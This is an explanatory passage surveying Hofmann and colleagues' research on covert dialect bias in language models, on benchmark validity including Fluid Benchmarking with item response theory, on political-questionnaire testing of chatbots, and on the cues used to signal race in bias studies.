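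### African American English or any unusual text?

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were responding to African American English (AAE) in particular or to any text that departs from the standard. They measured stereotype strength, the average association with AAE of the adjectives from the 1933 survey minus that of the other adjectives. For comparison, they damaged the Standardized American English (SAE) tweets by randomly inserting, deleting and swapping letters and words. The real AAE tweets scored 0.097 and the damaged SAE tweets 0.048, although the damaged text was much harder for the models to predict.

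Random noise still produced half the effect, which the researchers attribute to some of the damage looking like AAE, for instance when it deletes *is* or the final *g* of *feeling*. To check, they tested an error that does not occur in AAE, "he am going", and found that it evoked no stereotype. Genuine AAE features evoked stereotypes even in very short phrases, and habitual *be* had the strongest effect. Sentences with several such features evoked stronger stereotypes than sentences with one.

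They also compared dialects, using a different set of texts. AAE scored 0.029, Appalachian English 0.015 and Indian English 0.006, though the Indian English score was not significantly different from zero. Together, the noise and dialect comparisons make a general bias against unusual text an unlikely explanation for most of the effect. But they used only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, so the question remains open for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models closest to what the public was using.

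### Does human feedback hide prejudice?

Developers commonly hoped that larger models and training with human feedback would reduce bias. Larger models predicted African American English text better and showed less overt prejudice, but their covert stereotypes were stronger.

The claim about human feedback is based on one comparison, between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback and GPT-3 without it. Hofmann and colleagues rated the top five adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable).

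| | GPT-3 (no human feedback) | GPT-3.5 (human feedback) | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt, favourability | 0.22 | 1.05 | yes |
| Covert, favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 | no |
| Overt, stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | yes |
| Covert, stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | no |

Hofmann and his colleagues conclude that feedback training hides racism on the surface but leaves it in place underneath. The gap between overt and covert stereotypes is wider in GPT-3.5, but one pair of models cannot establish the cause. The comparison assumes that feedback was the only difference that mattered, and OpenAI has not published enough about the two models for outsiders to confirm this. The finding of "no significant change" in covert prejudice is also weak because it rests on only nine prompt wordings, so a moderate change in either direction could go undetected. The discussion section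 goes beyond the data in describing models trained with human feedback as having stronger covert prejudice, since the increase from 0.153 to 0.187 was not significant.

A better test measures the same model before and after the training. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did this with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using several training methods and sets of human preferences. The covert associations hardly changed, while the overt ones changed more easily. This supports the claim that ordinary feedback training does little to reduce covert prejudice. It gives less support to the idea that models hide negative covert associations behind positive overt ones. Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to AAE, and its overt associations with African Americans were negative on average. The training was also lighter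 than a company would use. Meta's fully trained version of Llama 3 had a different pattern, with most traits of every kind more associated with SAE.

Hofmann and his co-authors point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally, which may explain why feedback does not help. The program that learns to predict people's ratings may even lead the model to treat them less equally. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that such programs generally score answers in standard English higher, even when the user wrote in AAE.

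### Newer models and other dialects

All the models in the *Nature* paper are now obsolete, so its relevance today depends on replications. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model of the GPT-4 generation. They had the models score each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three models gave the SAE versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. Most of the differences were small to moderate, and the largest were in how articulate or sophisticated a tweet was rated. The differences grew when the models were given both versions side by side, as they might be when ranking applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average increase was about half.

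Kondapally and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap by training Llama to give the AAE version of a tweet the score it had given the SAE version. The gap narrowed for about half of the traits and widened for others.

Language models can also favour Standard American English (SAE) when predicting how a text continues. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models, including Phi-4, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1, and all six assigned higher probabilities to SAE continuations even after a text in African American English (AAE). The results varied more when the models had to choose between two continuations. After AAE, Phi-4 chose SAE 60 per cent of the time, but Gemma 3 chose AAE 63 per cent of the time.

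Hofmann joined a team that studied the question in Germany, where more than 40 per cent of people speak a regional dialect. For *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues paired 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations. They gave ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, one text by "Writer A" and one by "Writer B". The models then had to assign adjectives to the writers or make decisions about them, such as which should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker.

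On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (a stereotyped choice every time), GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for linking dialect to words like *uneducated* and 0.91 for the corresponding decisions. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. Bui and colleagues repeated the check with damaged text on newer models, and dialect produced the stronger bias for every trait except friendliness, though the difference was not always significant. The *Nature* paper had run this control only on older models. The near-maximum scores partly reflect the test format. A model that must divide adjectives between two writers cannot treat them the same, and the American study suggests that side-by-side comparison increases bias.

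Both studies contradict one part of the *Nature* paper. In the German study, stating that a person writes in dialect usually produced more bias than showing the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues likewise found that bias was generally as large or larger when the prompt named the dialect. But these studies named a dialect, whereas the *Nature* paper's overt test named a race. Developers have worked hard on what models say about Black people and probably very little on what they say about Bavarian. If so, the results are consistent, because training suppresses prejudice against the labels that developers have thought about, and these don't include the names of dialects. This explanation is narrower than a general rule that models show less prejudice when a prompt names a group.

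Covert dialect bias therefore persisted in models released up to 2025, though its size depends heavily on the task. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the method to housing decisions, using 260 sentences in AAE, SAE and two Nigerian varieties.

### Reasoning tasks and voices

A model can also disadvantage speakers of a dialect by answering them less accurately. Lin, Mao and colleagues, including Hofmann and Pierrehumbert, measured this in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), presented at ACL in 2025. They hired 13 speakers of AAE to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Every problem has a known answer, so the test does not require anyone to judge what counts as a stereotype.

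On average, the models answered 59.7 per cent of the problems correctly in SAE and 52.9 per cent in AAE. GPT-4o's score fell from 83.2 to 71.6 per cent, but about four-fifths of that loss came from the planning problems, and asking it to reason step by step cut its overall gap to about four points. For o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, the gap was 2.6 points, which was still statistically significant. Lin and colleagues ran these tests in late 2024. Reasoning of this kind has since become standard, so the gap may well be smaller in current models.

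Speech carries cues that writing leaves out, and speakers cannot easily hide them. Besides the award-winning EMNLP study of accents, Hofmann co-authored *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui et al., 2026), which found that audio models shifted towards gender-stereotyped adjectives and occupations based on the speaker's voice alone, and more strongly than in text-based interaction. Changing the pitch of the recording altered the bias, which suggests a possible remedy. The findings also mean that people who use voice because typing is difficult for them may face more stereotyping than people who type.

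In an independent study, *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) played 12 audio models recordings of 406 people with six different first languages, all reading the same English paragraph. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means accent made no difference to the answers, the models averaged 12 when suggesting hobbies for the speaker and 2 when assessing the speaker as a job candidate. The study tested foreign accents, not AAE, but the low score for hiring is a reason not to assume that a bias found in one task will be equally strong in another.

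## Whether tests of language models measure what they claim

Results that differ so much between tasks raise the question of what any one test of a model measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. The makers of benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing language models, face the same difficulty when they claim to measure something like reasoning.

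One example is AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils that researchers also use to test language models. Contestants may not use calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) that a high score therefore would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models found hard. The score is accurate for AIME questions but misleading as a measure of general mathematical ability.

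Hofmann wrote that study with 41 co-authors. For it, 29 specialists reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Most papers defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. These figures describe what researchers wrote about their benchmarks, so they do not show how many of the benchmarks are valid. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

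### Open data and checkpoints at Ai2

Open training data lets researchers check whether a model answered a question correctly only because the question was in its training text. While at Ai2, Hofmann worked on two large team projects that made such checks possible. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) presents three trillion tokens of training text drawn from more than four billion documents. About four-fifths comes from web pages, and the rest includes computer code, Reddit posts, scientific papers and books. Hofmann led an analysis of how many tokens a tokenizer needs for a given text, a subject close to his doctoral research.

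He was also third of 16 authors on *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built partly from Dolma. *Paloma* measures how well models predict text from 546 separate domains, such as individual Reddit forums and programming languages, whereas earlier researchers had often used one large mixture. The team trained six small models on different text collections, after removing documents that shared a paragraph with the test. They did not do this for code, because short lines repeat too often in it.

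Paloma mainly scores models by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the text that comes next. Magnusson and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of skill. One model had a perplexity of 14 on the academic papers in Dolma and 391,171 on those in another collection, although the two collections overlap in subject. Such gaps can come from how the files were processed, and are weak evidence of what the model has learned about the subject.

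Ai2 also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Models generally improve as they train, so later checkpoints should usually score higher on a benchmark. If the scores jump up and down instead, the benchmark is probably at fault.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

Hofmann used checkpoints in this way to test Fluid Benchmarking, a method he developed with nine coauthors at Ai2 and elsewhere. They presented the paper, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, in 2025 at COLM, a conference on language modelling. The method comes from computerized school and university exams in which a candidate who answers correctly gets a harder question next.

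It relies on item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing. An ordinary accuracy score counts every question equally. Item response theory gives each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, gives each model an ability *θ*, and relates them by a formula:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model's ability and a question's difficulty share one scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. Discrimination determines how steeply that chance rises as ability increases. Strong models often get questions with low discrimination wrong and weak ones often get them right, sometimes because the answer key is wrong.

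Hofmann and his coauthors estimated *a* and *b* for every question in six existing benchmarks from the published results of 102 models. With those values fixed, they could calculate how much information a question would add about a particular model:

information = *a*² × P × (1 − P)

The product P × (1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so the most useful question is one the model is equally likely to get right or wrong. The table illustrates this with invented values, with a strong model at *θ* = 2 and a weak one at *θ* = −2.

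| | Strong model: chance of right answer | Strong model: information | Weak model: chance of right answer | Weak model: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question (*b* = −2, *a* = 1) | 98% | 0.018 | 50% | 0.250 |
| Hard question (*b* = 2, *a* = 1) | 50% | 0.250 | 2% | 0.018 |
| Hard question, poor discrimination (*b* = 2, *a* = 0.3) | 50% | 0.023 | 23% | 0.016 |

The strong model will almost certainly answer the easy question correctly, so a tester learns almost nothing from the answer. The tester would need about 14 such questions to learn as much as from one well-matched hard question. The poorly discriminating question is of little use for either model.

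The program gives every model the same first question and estimates the model's ability from the answer. It then repeatedly picks the unused question that is most informative at the current estimate and updates the estimate after each answer, stopping after a set number of questions. The final ability estimate replaces the percentage of correct answers as the model's score.

### Does the method work?

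The researchers tested Fluid Benchmarking on checkpoints of six models with between 2.8 and 65 billion parameters, measuring efficiency, validity, variance and saturation. Efficiency is the number of questions needed. For validity, they used a model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another meant to measure the same ability, and counted how many places the prediction was off. For variance, they added up the changes in score between successive checkpoints and divided by the overall improvement, so a steady rise gives a value of about 1. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that further progress no longer shows. They measured this by how consistently scores rose during training, with a maximum of 1.

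One baseline was the common practice of picking questions at random and reporting accuracy. Another used random questions but scored the answers with item response theory. The researchers also compared five published methods. Anchor Points picks representative questions from clusters of similar ones, tinyBenchmarks and metabench use item response theory to choose a fixed set, and SMART and MAGI select harder questions. The table shows averages for 100 questions per benchmark, alongside accuracy on the complete benchmarks.

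| | Random questions, accuracy | Random questions, item response theory | tinyBenchmarks | Fluid Benchmarking | All questions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: places off (lower is better) | 16.9 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| Variance (lower is better) | 19.8 | 17.8 | 30.5 | 6.1 | 23.8 |
| Saturation: consistency of rise (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Fluid Benchmarking beat all five published methods on validity, variance and saturation when each used the same number of questions, though its lead over metabench in validity was tiny. Most of the gain in validity comes from scoring with item response theory, while most of the reduction in variance comes from choosing the questions adaptively. This helps to explain why scores from tinyBenchmarks, which uses item response theory with a fixed set of questions, fluctuated more than those from random selection.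 Fluid Benchmarking also selects fewer mislabelled questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, a set of 100 random questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for the adaptive sets.

The best-known result also comes from MMLU, where Fluid Benchmarking had higher validity and lower variance than random selection while using one-fiftieth as many questions. MMLU is a favourable case, because on average across the benchmarks, ten adaptive questions did slightly worse than 500 random ones. They were off by 10.1 places, compared with 9.1, and had a variance of 10.7, compared with 10.2. The variance of 23.8 for complete benchmarks is oddly high, since more questions should reduce noise. The measure divides by overall improvement, so a few models that hardly improved on a test may dominate the average. Fluid Benchmarking clearly reduces variance,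 but the size of the reduction is less certain.

The method also depends on difficulty values estimated from older models. Questions that none of the 102 models answered correctly all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the program could not tell which were harder, and a much stronger model would quickly reach them. Hofmann and his coauthors therefore recommend re-estimating the values regularly. The order of difficulty could also change, for example if a fact was rare in older training text but is common in newer text. The six test models and their close relatives were not among the 102, so the values do carry over to other models of broadly similar ability. Nobody has shown that they hold for the far stronger models of late 2026, and the experiments did not cover models trained with human feedback.

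The validity measure in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* is also limited. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) distinguishes convergent validity, where tests of the same ability agree, from discriminant validity, where tests of different abilities give different results. The measure covers only convergent validity, and two benchmarks can agree because they share a flaw. Hofmann's team ran into a problem with discriminant validity when they tried a single ability scale for all six benchmarks. A model called Amber scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, as its training went on, but its estimated ability on that test rose because the common scale favoured questions that followed the general trend. The team went back to a separate scale for each benchmark.

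### Political questionnaires for chatbots

Unlike most questions of ability, questions about values usually have no right answer, so a tester has to decide what counts as a model's opinion. Many researchers have used the Political Compass Test, a website questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". People choose from four degrees of agreement and disagreement, with no neutral option, and the site places them on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales. Röttger and colleagues, with Hofmann as joint first author, found 12 studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts designed to make the model pick an option.

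When the team removed that pressure, most of the ten models they tested rarely picked an answer. Neither version of GPT-4 ever did, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, did not for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 responses that gave no answer, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Stronger instructions had uneven effects. Adding "or I will lose my job" produced more answers from one version of GPT-3.5 but stopped the Llama 2 models from answering.

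Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Rewording reversed its answer in this way on 23 of the 62 statements. For both models tested this way, GPT-3.5 and Mistral, rewording the question could move the overall result by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart.

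The team then dropped the multiple-choice format and asked the two models to write, for example, a blog post that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 reversed its majority position on 19 statements and Mistral on 23. On economic statements, about two-thirds of the changes were towards the right, and on social ones most were towards the libertarian side. Every reversal was from agreement to disagreement, so the models may have agreed more readily with statements in a questionnaire. In that case, the apparent political shift depends partly on the wording of those statements.

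Some researchers still defend the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed options lose nuance but argues that they make large-scale comparisons practical. It also cites evidence that different questionnaires place models on the same side. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this defense, because both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart however the team worded the multiple-choice question. This consistency supports a rough claim about how a model answers questionnaires, but not a claim about what it will write when a user asks for help with an essay, which is what usually worries people.

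Röttger, Hofmann and their coauthors recommend testing models the way people use them, varying the wording, and limiting claims to the setting tested. Princeton researchers came close to following this advice in an audit before the 2026 US midterm elections, described in the CITP Blog post *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They had 160 people in five states ask election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts. Each participant asked the questions twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off, so the researchers could measure the effect of personalization as well as political slant.

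### Four ways to signal race

Tests for racial bias involve a similar choice, because researchers must decide how to signal a person's race. Most studies use one cue, such as a first name, and treat the result as the model's behaviour towards the group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, EMNLP 2026) tests whether the choice of cue matters. Hofmann is one of the paper's two senior authors.

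The study used 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone has broken the law. The right answer never depends on race. The prompts signalled race through a first name, an earlier conversation, an explicit label such as "User is a Black male", or a translation of the request into African American English (AAE). The models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

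For each cue, the researchers recorded how it changed the answer to every prompt, then calculated how closely these changes correlated between cues, with 1 being a perfect match. Different lists of names associated with Black people changed the answers in almost identical ways (0.99), and names matched explicit labels fairly well (0.84). Dialect matched the other cues least, at 0.49 on average. The choice of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled did.

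Conclusions about bias were just as unstable. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues showed racial bias in opposite directions, by more than sampling error would explain. A study using only one cue would have found a different direction of bias from the majority of cues 32 per cent of the time. The direction found using dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations.

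This complicates research that uses dialect as its cue, including matched guise probing. A model's bias against text in African American English (AAE) doesn't show how it treats Black people in general, many of whom do not write in the dialect. Translating a request into AAE also changes more than its racial associations. The AAE versions had a lower reading level, by a formula based on sentence and word length, and reading level helped to predict the models' answers in all nine combinations.

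The best reply is that dialect need not be a proxy for anything, because people who write in AAE receive whatever answers their writing produces, whether or not the model connects it with race. For example, when Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet its answers differed more between the dialects than the other two models' answers did. The differences were between 4 and 8 per cent and did not all go in the same direction. Disagreement between cues is also to be expected from the *Nature* paper's main finding, that models respond differently to dialect and to a named race.

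Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that a model's guess about a user's race is weak evidence of what its answers depend on. OLMo 2 guessed "White" for almost every user unless the prompt stated otherwise, so its advice could still be affected by an association that doesn't show up in its guesses. In the German study, Bui and colleagues thought that their models probably inferred a writer's background from dialect, but they left the question for further work.

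Research on gender supports the reply more strongly. In *It's How You Ask*, Field (2026) found that four models wrote shorter and less sophisticated documents when prompts contained features more common in women's language, such as hedges and tag questions ("isn't it?"). Signing the prompt with a woman's or a man's name made no difference. The effect of language remained after controlling for prompt complexity, so reading level is unlikely to explain all such results.

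Dialect studies can therefore support claims about how models treat people who write in a dialect. Calling the bias racial requires further evidence. The *Nature* paper provides some, because the adjectives it reports match old stereotypes of African Americans. To make claims about Black Americans as a whole, researchers would also need to test names and stated identities and, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, report the result for each cue separately.
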